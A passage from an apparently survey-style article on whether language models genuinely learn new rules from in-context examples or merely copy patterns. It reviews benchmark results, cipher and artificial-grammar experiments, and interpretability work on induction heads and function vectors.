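| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 105 | 128 |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 18 | 17 |
| Check the result of adding and removing items from a stack | 73% | 97 | 263 |
| Check a reversed string | 61% | 86 | 567 |

The models usually needed 50 to 100 examples to do their best. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, models given enough examples still averaged 80% on counting zeros and 92% on finding the pattern. They could therefore do these tasks from the examples alone. But deciding whether a count is even is a standard exercise, and the models may have recognised it. On reversal, where the symbols were stranger, they scored 51% without meaningful instructions, about the same as guessing.

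In the ninth task, the model has to give the vending machine's final balance instead of judging whether a given balance is right. The best average accuracy was only 16%, and more examples hardly helped. De Wynter interprets this as a complete inability to learn the task. However, execution errors could account for much of the failure. The prices are in the question, so the model only has to add and subtract, but most of the prompts limited the answer to three tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps.

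#### What the shifts changed

Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts. The average slope was −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts and −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples. The reported spreads suggest that these slopes are in percentage points per step from one test set to the next. If so, the total drop was about 6 points with chain of thought and 2 points with examples alone. GPT-4o had the largest drop with chain of thought, about 11 points.

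De Wynter concludes that chain of thought makes a model depend too heavily on the examples it has seen. But the strings also grew much longer on several tasks, which could explain some of the decline. Reversal had the steepest decline, and its strings grew the most. A model could have learned to check a reversed string and still fail to track its position in one with over 500 characters.

Parse failures are another possible cause. When de Wynter left out answers in the wrong format, chain of thought's sensitivity to the shift became hard to see. De Wynter regards this as a reason to keep those answers in the score, but it could also mean that the shift mainly caused formatting errors. Chain-of-thought answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off the working on long strings.

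#### A very strict definition of learning

De Wynter says that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. The standard comes from a theory of machine learning called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". A model f has learned a task if, for test questions E from any distribution,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it.

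In the usual version of PAC learning, the test questions come from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter's version allows them to come from a different one. No learner can always succeed in that setting, because the examples may not contain enough information to identify the rule.

De Wynter also reports that traditional methods, such as decision trees, beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks. These methods had 2,000 training examples, while the prompts contained at most 100, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns better from the same data.

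### Consistent and random ciphers

Recognition and learning usually both contribute to a model's score. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) proposes separating them by disguising some of the words in an ordinary task with one of two ciphers.

In the reversible cipher, each chosen word always has the same replacement. For example, "superb" might always become "carpet" and "dull" always become "window". In the random cipher, the replacement is chosen afresh each time, so "superb" might be "carpet" in one review and "ladder" in the next. There is then no code to work out. The measure of learning is

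A_reversible − A_random

where each A is the accuracy with that cipher. Both ciphers disguise the same words, so a model can use the remaining words to recognise the task equally well in either case. Subtracting removes that contribution.

A positive difference would show that the model used the consistent replacements, but not that it deciphered them. It might associate "carpet" with favourable reviews without working out that it means "superb". Asking the model to translate "carpet" would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The difference could also be zero even if the model can decipher replacements, because a short prompt may never show the disguised words that matter in the question.

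The particular code is new to the model, but substitution ciphers are not, and its training data probably includes explanations of how to break them. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn a new mapping, which is a weaker ability than learning a new algorithm.

### Learning an artificial language

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses languages that have a grammar but no meaning. In one of them, the smallest units include three we can call A (written 31 or 123), B (65 or 645) and C (87 or 987). A larger unit can be B, A and C in that order, so 65, 31 and 87 give 653187. These larger units combine in the same way into still larger ones, up to a complete string.

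The researchers prompted 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, with strings from the language and no instructions. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to new valid strings and to invalid strings one edit away from a valid one. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

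With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and the Llama-3 models 0.59, so the better models learned part of the grammar from the prompt. After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for instance), every model scored above 0.99. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting, though for three models with about 7 billion weights, prompting came close.

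In-context learning also depended heavily on which symbols the language used. With the same grammar, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst on tokens that had barely appeared in its training data. A model that had learned only the structure would do equally well with any symbols. Replacing familiar keywords with meaningless codes likewise lowered accuracy on the addition prompts of Zhou, Nova and colleagues.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the altered languages. Both prompting and fine-tuning worked well only for the language closest to the original. The researchers describe this as limited generalisation, but a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should reject strings from the altered languages that break its rules. Because the rules changed, the experiment did not test a shift in difficulty.

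The example grammar couldn't properly test whether a model can handle longer strings than those it has seen. None of its rules can be applied inside itself, so its strings have a maximum length. Nested brackets would work better, since a model could see examples nested two or three deep and then judge strings nested ten deep.

### Choosing among known functions

Results like these may fit the theory that Tong and colleagues build on, in which a model selects among tasks it saw in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this theory in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* To control everything the models had seen, they trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on a single kind of function, such as linear or quadratic, and then gave them examples of another kind in the prompt.

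The networks fitted the new data with the kind of function they had already learned. For example, a learner that can fit only straight lines, given the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) on the curve y = x², would fit y = 2x − ⅓. It would predict about 5.7 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. More points would improve the line, but the learner still couldn't fit the curve.

Each input had 20 numbers. When the network trained on linear functions was tested on unfamiliar functions, its error rose sharply if the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. Ordinary linear regression has the same weakness when the number of examples equals the number of unknown weights, which was also 20 here. This is good evidence that the network was doing something close to linear regression.

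A network trained on three kinds of function did about as well on a new kind as the best of the networks trained on only one. Wang and colleagues explain the choice with a simplified mathematical model. If π_A and π_B are the weights that two training tasks have before the prompt, their weights afterwards have the ratio

(π_A / π_B) × e^(S + F)

In a long enough prompt, S is positive if the inputs look more like those of task A than those of task B. F is zero or positive if A fits the examples at least as well as B does.

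The term S suggests another way the difficulty of the examples could affect a model. If the training data usually paired one method with short problems and another with long ones, short examples in the prompt could favour the first method even if both methods fit them equally well. The experiments did not test this.

#### How much the selection view explains

"Selecting" a function can involve a lot of learning. A network trained on linear functions can find the weights of a new linear function, and there are infinitely many of these. It learns the weights from the prompt, though not the idea of a linear function. A large language model also has far more kinds of function to draw on than a network trained on one or three.

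Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested a real language model, Llama-3-8B. They gave each word one of ten labels by applying a random linear rule to the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The model scored close to 10%, the same as guessing, but did much better when it only had to find a word's label earlier in the prompt.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts had at most about 1,000 examples and the rule had many more weights. Llama-3-8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, so a rule with ten labels has about 41,000 weights. The researchers point out that a GPT-2 network learned this kind of task, but it had been trained on many similar rules. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Codex did better than guessing on a similar rule with only 16 numbers per input.

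### Combining known functions

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, propose that models can chain tasks they know, not just select one. For example, a model could perform the new task of labelling unfavourable reviews "bar" by judging the sentiment and then replacing "negative" with "bar".

Researchers compared two ways of making a task unfamiliar to Meta's Llama 2. When they replaced the labels with random words, the largest model's average score rose above 80 out of 100 with enough examples. When they kept the labels but turned the reviews' text into nonsense in a consistent way, the model did no better than guessing. The composition view predicts this difference, because a model can still judge the sentiment of a normal review but has nothing familiar to start from in a nonsensical one.

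However, the nonsense task was very hard to learn from so few examples. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored around 50, and random guessing scored 41. The model learned the task less well than this classifier, but its failure doesn't show that it could never learn such a mapping.

Li and colleagues then tested the second step, replacing the labels, with 500 random replacements. The better the model learned a replacement separately, the better it tended to do on the combined task, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. This is consistent with the model composing the steps, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

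The model also did much better with familiar replacements. On a dataset with many categories, it scored 96 when each label was replaced with a synonym but only 60 when each was replaced with a random word, even though the correct replacement was in the prompt and the model only had to look it up.

The composition view can explain almost any success, which is a problem. Li and colleagues show that a chain of synonyms can lead from "positive" to "tang". If a model knows enough small steps, some chain of them will produce nearly any mapping, so proponents of the view need to specify in advance which chains are too long or too unusual. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formal account is incomplete.

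Models sometimes fail even when a task combines only two steps. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B tasks such as finding a word's opposite and spelling it backwards, so that "hot" should give "dloc". The model rarely did this. It was more likely to spell the original word backwards ("toh"), but that was rare too. Reversing letters is hard for models that read text in multi-letter tokens, which may explain part of the failure.

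### Does combining known steps count as learning?

Learning an algorithm nearly always means combining steps one already knows, so doing this should count as learning. For example, a pupil who can already multiply, subtract, compare and bring down digits still has to learn long division, which consists of these steps.

A chain of two steps, such as judging a review and renaming the label, is a very simple algorithm. An algorithm that works on inputs of any size must also specify what to repeat, what to remember between steps and when to stop. A model that infers these from examples has learned something substantial, even if it could already do each step.

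An invented operation can test whether a model can learn a procedure it has not met in training. The operation combines two numbers of equal length, column by column from the right, writing the larger digit in the first column, the smaller in the second, the larger in the third, and so on. Whenever the two digits are equal, it writes 0 and starts again with the larger digit in the next column. For example, 352 ⋆ 471 = 452, and 7354 ⋆ 2614 = 7350. A model that wrote the 0 but did not start again would answer 2610 to the second problem.

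Every step is familiar, but the combination is very unlikely to appear in training data. The rule works for numbers of any length, so the researcher could ask the same twelve-digit questions after showing either three-digit or twelve-digit examples. The examples must include equal digits in the odd columns, because that is where starting again changes the result. A zero-shot prompt with only the symbol ⋆ would give the model no way to find the rule, so any large gain would have to come from the examples.

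### New rules and procedures for recent models

CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can use knowledge that is new to them. Experts wrote 500 documents, such as a description of an imaginary country's legal system or the manual for a fictional drone service, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge alone barely helped.

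The researchers tested ten leading models from 2025. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

The scoring may understate how well the models learn. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model fails the task if it misses any of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Some criteria concern the format of the answer, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failed solutions contained format errors.

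Most of CL-bench states the rules in the prompt. A model that follows a drone manual, for example, has learned a procedure from the prompt but did not have to infer it from examples. One category requires models to discover patterns in data or work within simulated environments, and models averaged only about 12% on it. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder than applying stated ones.

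The detailed scores make that less clear. On the tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1%, above its average for the whole benchmark. It did worse on observational data (16.8%), and most models scored below 11% in the simulated environments. This category also had the longest inputs, and the models generally did worse as inputs grew.

#### Rules shown in pictures

*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test that uses diagrams, manuals and videos. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 26.5% of 102 tasks but met 76.6% of the individual criteria.

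The researchers looked for the cause of the failures on a smaller set of tasks. The same model solved 37.5% of these tasks in their original form, none without the teaching material, and 75% when the researchers put the teaching material and the question into clear text. At least on these tasks, many of the failures came from trouble reading the pictures or finding the relevant details, rather than from an inability to use a new rule.

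#### Worked examples in theoretical physics

Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, come closer to the question of learning from worked examples. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to algebra software and asked it to analyse small disturbances in modified theories of gravity. These calculations follow a general recipe, but the details vary. Eight of the nine problems used theories that nobody had analysed in this way before.

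With ten worked examples in the prompt, the model solved five of the nine problems. With three of those examples it also solved five, though not the same five. The researchers then replaced one of the three with an example designed to address the common mistakes, and the model solved more than five.

This test included a kind of difficulty shift, because some of the problems contained higher derivatives, which require an extra stage of work and appeared in none of the ten examples. The tailored example succeeded, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from gaps in the examples, although the researchers wrote that example after seeing how the model had failed on these same problems.

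The results don't show how much of the method the model learned from the prompt. Every prompt contained either worked examples or a written recipe, so there is no baseline score without that help. The model also attempted each problem only once. Still, it did research-level calculations on new theories by following a method shown in the prompt, which would be hard to do by copying the form of the solutions.

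### Inferring a rule from a few grids

ARC-AGI-2 requires a model to find the rule for itself, in coloured-grid puzzles like those Beger and colleagues used. The rule might involve moving shapes, completing a symmetrical pattern or recolouring objects according to their size.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The general claim that language models cannot infer a new rule from a few examples is therefore out of date.

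The rules mostly combine familiar ideas such as shape, number and symmetry, so the composition view would also predict a high score. Developers can train models on similar puzzles, which may teach the models what kinds of rule to look for. But a model still has to work out which rule applies to each puzzle, and that counts as learning by the standard suggested above.

Beger and colleagues' results with o3 showed that a model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. A wrong rule that fits one grid might fail on a larger or more complicated one.

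The two ARC-AGI-2 scores also don't measure the effect of a difficulty shift, because each puzzle comes with one fixed set of examples. Without the example grids, a model would have almost no chance of finding the right answer, so nearly all of its accuracy is a gain from demonstrations. But the scores don't show whether that gain would stay the same with easier or harder examples.

Researchers could test this with rules that work on grids of any size, such as "fill every closed shape with the colour of its outline". They would show the model examples on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 squares, with each set sufficient to identify the rule, and then ask the same 20 × 20 questions every time. If accuracy were as high after the small examples as after the large ones, the model would have learned a rule that it could apply to grids much larger than those in the examples.

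## What do a model's internals and training history show?

The tests so far infer a model's procedure from its answers. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model or compare versions saved during training. They have found some mechanisms that copy from the prompt and others that represent an inferred task or rule. A model can contain both, and its tendency to copy a pattern or solve the problem can reverse after only 1% more training.

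### Induction heads

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Suppose the name "Mira Okafor" appears near the start of a text, each word is one token, and the model has just read "Mira" again:

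1. A head in an earlier layer has added to each token a record of the token before it. "Okafor" therefore carries the information that it follows "Mira".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token that followed "Mira" before and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "Okafor".

This works for any two words, so it is a simple algorithm, though only for copying. Switching off the induction heads in small models sharply reduced in-context learning. Altering the design of some models changed when the heads formed during training, and the sudden improvement in in-context learning moved with them.

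Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads, which match tokens that are alike but not identical, may account for most in-context learning in large models. They call the evidence preliminary, and in large models it is mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Names and phrases recur in long texts, so a model can do well on this measure without using demonstrations to solve a new problem.

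Finding an induction head doesn't prove mimicry either, because copying can sometimes carry out a correct procedure. The coin-flip task has only four possible steps, because the coin shows heads or tails and the next person either flips it or doesn't. If the worked demonstrations contain all four, a model could find the matching step each time and copy its result. As long as it wrote down the coin's state after each person, it would get the right answer for a list of any length.

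### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal state that represents the task itself, such as finding a word's opposite. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model correct demonstrations of the task and record each head's average output just before the answer.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, then replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average. Select the heads that do most to restore the right answer across many tasks. In GPT-J, the researchers used ten.
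3. Add together the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
4. Add the vector to the model's internal state while it reads a new word with no demonstrations.

When the prompt contained no demonstrations, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the largest Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x" means', adding the vector for opposites raised how often it gave the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%.

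This is strong evidence that the vector represents the task, but the vector doesn't contain the procedure for doing it. Todd and colleagues say that it triggers a procedure the model already has. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that those layers carry out the procedure. Function vectors are therefore a plausible mechanism for task recognition, but finding one doesn't show that the model learned how to do the task from the prompt.

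Some vectors can be combined. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", the researchers added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J scored 60% with the combined vector and 32% with ten demonstrations. The same method failed when the task was to give the opposite of the last word, scoring 7% compared with 25% for demonstrations.

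*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing the heads that produce function vectors reduced accuracy after demonstrations far more than removing induction heads did. Some heads do both jobs. In models with more than a billion weights, removing only the induction heads that were not among the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. However, induction heads mattered more in most of the models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from calling two different abilities "in-context learning".

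Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads develop before function-vector heads in Pythia, a family of models from 2023 whose developers published versions from throughout training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that copying helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

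Function vectors don't work on every newer model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they did not get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without demonstrations.

### A new arithmetic rule inside a model

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced how models learn a rule that contradicts ordinary addition. The examples are sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so the answer to 3 + 3 should be 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and more examples always helped. The right answer never appeared among the examples in this test, so the models could not have copied it.

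The researchers then looked inside Google's Gemma-2 9B. In their account, the model computes the ordinary answer to an example, such as 2, and then processes the 3 given in the prompt instead. One group of attention heads detects the difference. At the new question, a second group retrieves that difference and shifts the ordinary answer up by one.

To test this, they replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs after ordinary sums. Accuracy on the new rule fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. They also added the outputs of the original six heads and three others to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number, which pushed its answer towards the next number up.

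These interventions are good evidence that Gemma inferred a rule from the examples and combined it with a skill it already had. But adding 1 is a single step, so they don't show that Gemma could infer a procedure with several steps.

The same heads contribute to addition in base 8, where the model does much worse. The base-10 sum is also correct in base 8 if the last digits add up to 7 or less. Otherwise, at least one digit differs. The researchers gave Gemma 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 examples in each prompt.

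| Last digits add up to | Base-8 sum | Ordinary answer | Correctly adjusted or left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14% |

If the last digits are random and the other column never carries, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 59%, close to the 56% that a model would score by always using ordinary addition. Gemma's overall score would therefore be almost useless for judging whether it had learned base 8.

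### Reasoning about unfamiliar symbols

Networks can learn methods that go well beyond copying if their training requires it. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on lists of facts such as "ab = c". The letters stand for the elements of a group, an algebraic system such as adding hours on a clock, where 9 and 5 make 2. The letters' meanings change with every prompt, so the networks can't memorise them.

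Early in training, the network did badly on questions whose answers it could not copy from the prompt. Its accuracy on these questions then rose abruptly and became nearly perfect. The researchers identified two of the methods behind this:

- If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d acts like a zero in addition, so "dp" must equal p.
- If the prompt contains "ab = g", then "ac" can't also be g, because in a group different second letters always give different results. Each known fact therefore rules out an answer.

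The network got only about 60% right on questions that required chaining several facts together. It also kept a head that copied answers blindly. When the researchers planted a false fact next to the true one, this head supported both answers.

These networks had trained only on such problems. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The researchers used mostly newly invented processes with hidden states to generate long strings containing only two or three different letters. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating it after every letter.

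The models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. By then, the researchers could read these probabilities from the models' internal states with a simple linear formula. The fit was between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, where 1 is perfect. Replacing this part of the internal state with unrelated probabilities made the predictions much worse, while inserting suitable ones did little harm. This is evidence against pure copying, but the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and a prompt of thousands of letters is very different from a few solved examples.

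### One wrong demonstration

A model may represent the right rule and still answer using a different one. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four open models arithmetic problems with a hidden operator (plus, minus or times). In one prompt, 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13 indicate addition, but 7 ? 2 = 5 indicates subtraction. The model then has to solve 6 ? 3.

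Three examples against one should be enough. Suppose a learner considers the operators equally likely at first and expects 5% of examples to be wrong, split evenly between the other two operators. The odds of addition over subtraction are then

(0.95³ × 0.025) / (0.95 × 0.025³) = 1,444

Yet a single wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58, across this task and a similar one with invented words. Even one wrong example out of eight lowered accuracy, by an amount that depended on its position.

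When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had used the bad example's operator in 81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two wrong operators. The model was applying a rule consistent with one example and giving that example far too much weight.

Jiao and colleagues could detect both operators in the models' middle layers, while a preference for one answer emerged only in the late layers. They propose that the models first represent the conflict and then fail to resolve it. The middle-layer finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained their detectors to tell whether an operator appears anywhere in the examples. Both operators do appear, so a perfect learner could give the same readings.

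They also switched off the heads that seemed most responsible, which improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% for Qwen3-4B. These heads contribute to the problem but explain only a small part of it. The largest of the four models has 8 billion weights, and much larger models may cope better.

### Copying tasks through training

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, asked whether in-context learning is memorisation or a genuine algorithm. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, along with several Llama 3 models, on six tasks:

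- repeating a sequence of random tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt
- doing the same when other tokens interrupt the sequence
- returning the token at a certain position in a list
- giving a label that depends on which token a list contains
- translating common words
- answering a question after two countries have swapped capitals.

The first four use random tokens, so the models can't have seen the same sequences in training. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights still repeated 93% or more of the sequences correctly, so memorisation can't fully explain the result.

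But the models were less accurate with rarer tokens, though a rule that works for any token should handle rare and common ones equally well. They also had trouble with positions in the middle of a list. The table gives accuracy on lists of four tokens.

| Token to return | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

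Picking one of the four at random would give 25%, so Pythia had hardly learned to return the second or third token.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a form of generalisation rather than memorisation, but that it still depends on the statistics of the training data and so is not a symbolic algorithm, meaning one that works regardless of which symbols it handles. The case against an algorithm is weaker than the case against memorisation, because a model could follow the right procedure but make more execution errors with tokens it represents poorly. Token frequency may also not fully explain the results. The researchers estimated it from each token's position in the model's vocabulary, but performance was better with common whole words than with tokens from any part of that list, including the most frequent part.

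Saved versions of Pythia show that the models learned to repeat sequences between training steps 512 and 1,000, starting with common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant. Translation improved much more gradually. Niu and colleagues infer that neither more training nor larger models would remove the gap. That is plausible for models like Pythia, but extending the claim from models with 12 billion weights to the leading models of 2026 is a long extrapolation.

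### Sudden changes between copying and solving

Pythia's abilities mostly developed in one direction, but newer models can switch back and forth during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed OLMo 3, a family of open models from 2025, through training. One of their tests uses arithmetic problems whose answers count upwards, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The next problem is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8.

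The actual test used 32 examples, so continuing the pattern would give 33. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. OLMo 3 32B, which has 32 billion weights, scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

Several checks make noise an unlikely explanation:

- The researchers averaged the scores over four random selections of examples.
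- Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems, stayed stable over the course of training.
- The probabilities swung as well as the scores, so the swings did not come from tiny changes that happened to tip the answer.
- One extra training step hardly changed the probabilities, even when the researchers made the step unusually large.
- Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them.

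Apertus, another family of open models, showed similar swings. So did other tests on OLMo 3, including one with flipped labels.

Wen and colleagues suggest that mechanisms for copying and solving compete for limited space in the model, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo 3 32B on data from periods when the model had moved towards copying or towards solving. The model kept copying when trained on the first set and kept solving when trained on the second, while with randomly chosen data it kept switching between the two. This supports a role for the data, but the researchers did not identify the competing mechanisms inside the model.

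The model may still have been able to subtract when it scored 0%, since its scores on ordinary maths problems stayed stable. Answering 33 isn't clearly mimicry, because "count up by one" fits all 32 examples and random sums would almost never produce such a sequence. The test therefore measures which of two rules a model prefers, and that preference reversed twice within 40 billion tokens.

Calling a whole model a "learner" or a "mimic" is unreliable because the label would vary between saved versions and between tasks. The OLMo 3 version saved at 2.19 trillion tokens would get one label, and the versions saved just before and after it would get the other. Across saved versions, the correlation between scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels was only 0.43, even though the two sets should test nearly the same thing. The correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was near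 zero. Correlations were higher in larger models, so a general label may become more accurate as models grow.

Wen and colleagues ran these prompting tests on versions of models that had not yet had the further training developers do before release. Some differences between versions can survive that training. The team took one version that had done consistently well on the tests and one that had done badly, and trained both on maths. The first then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the second 29.8%, although the second had seen more data in its original training.

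*NPHardEval* compared models but did not test versions of the same model from different points in its training. Researchers could repeat its test on several saved versions of a model like OLMo 3. If easier examples lowered accuracy in one version but not in those just before and after it, the result would be weak evidence about the model in general.
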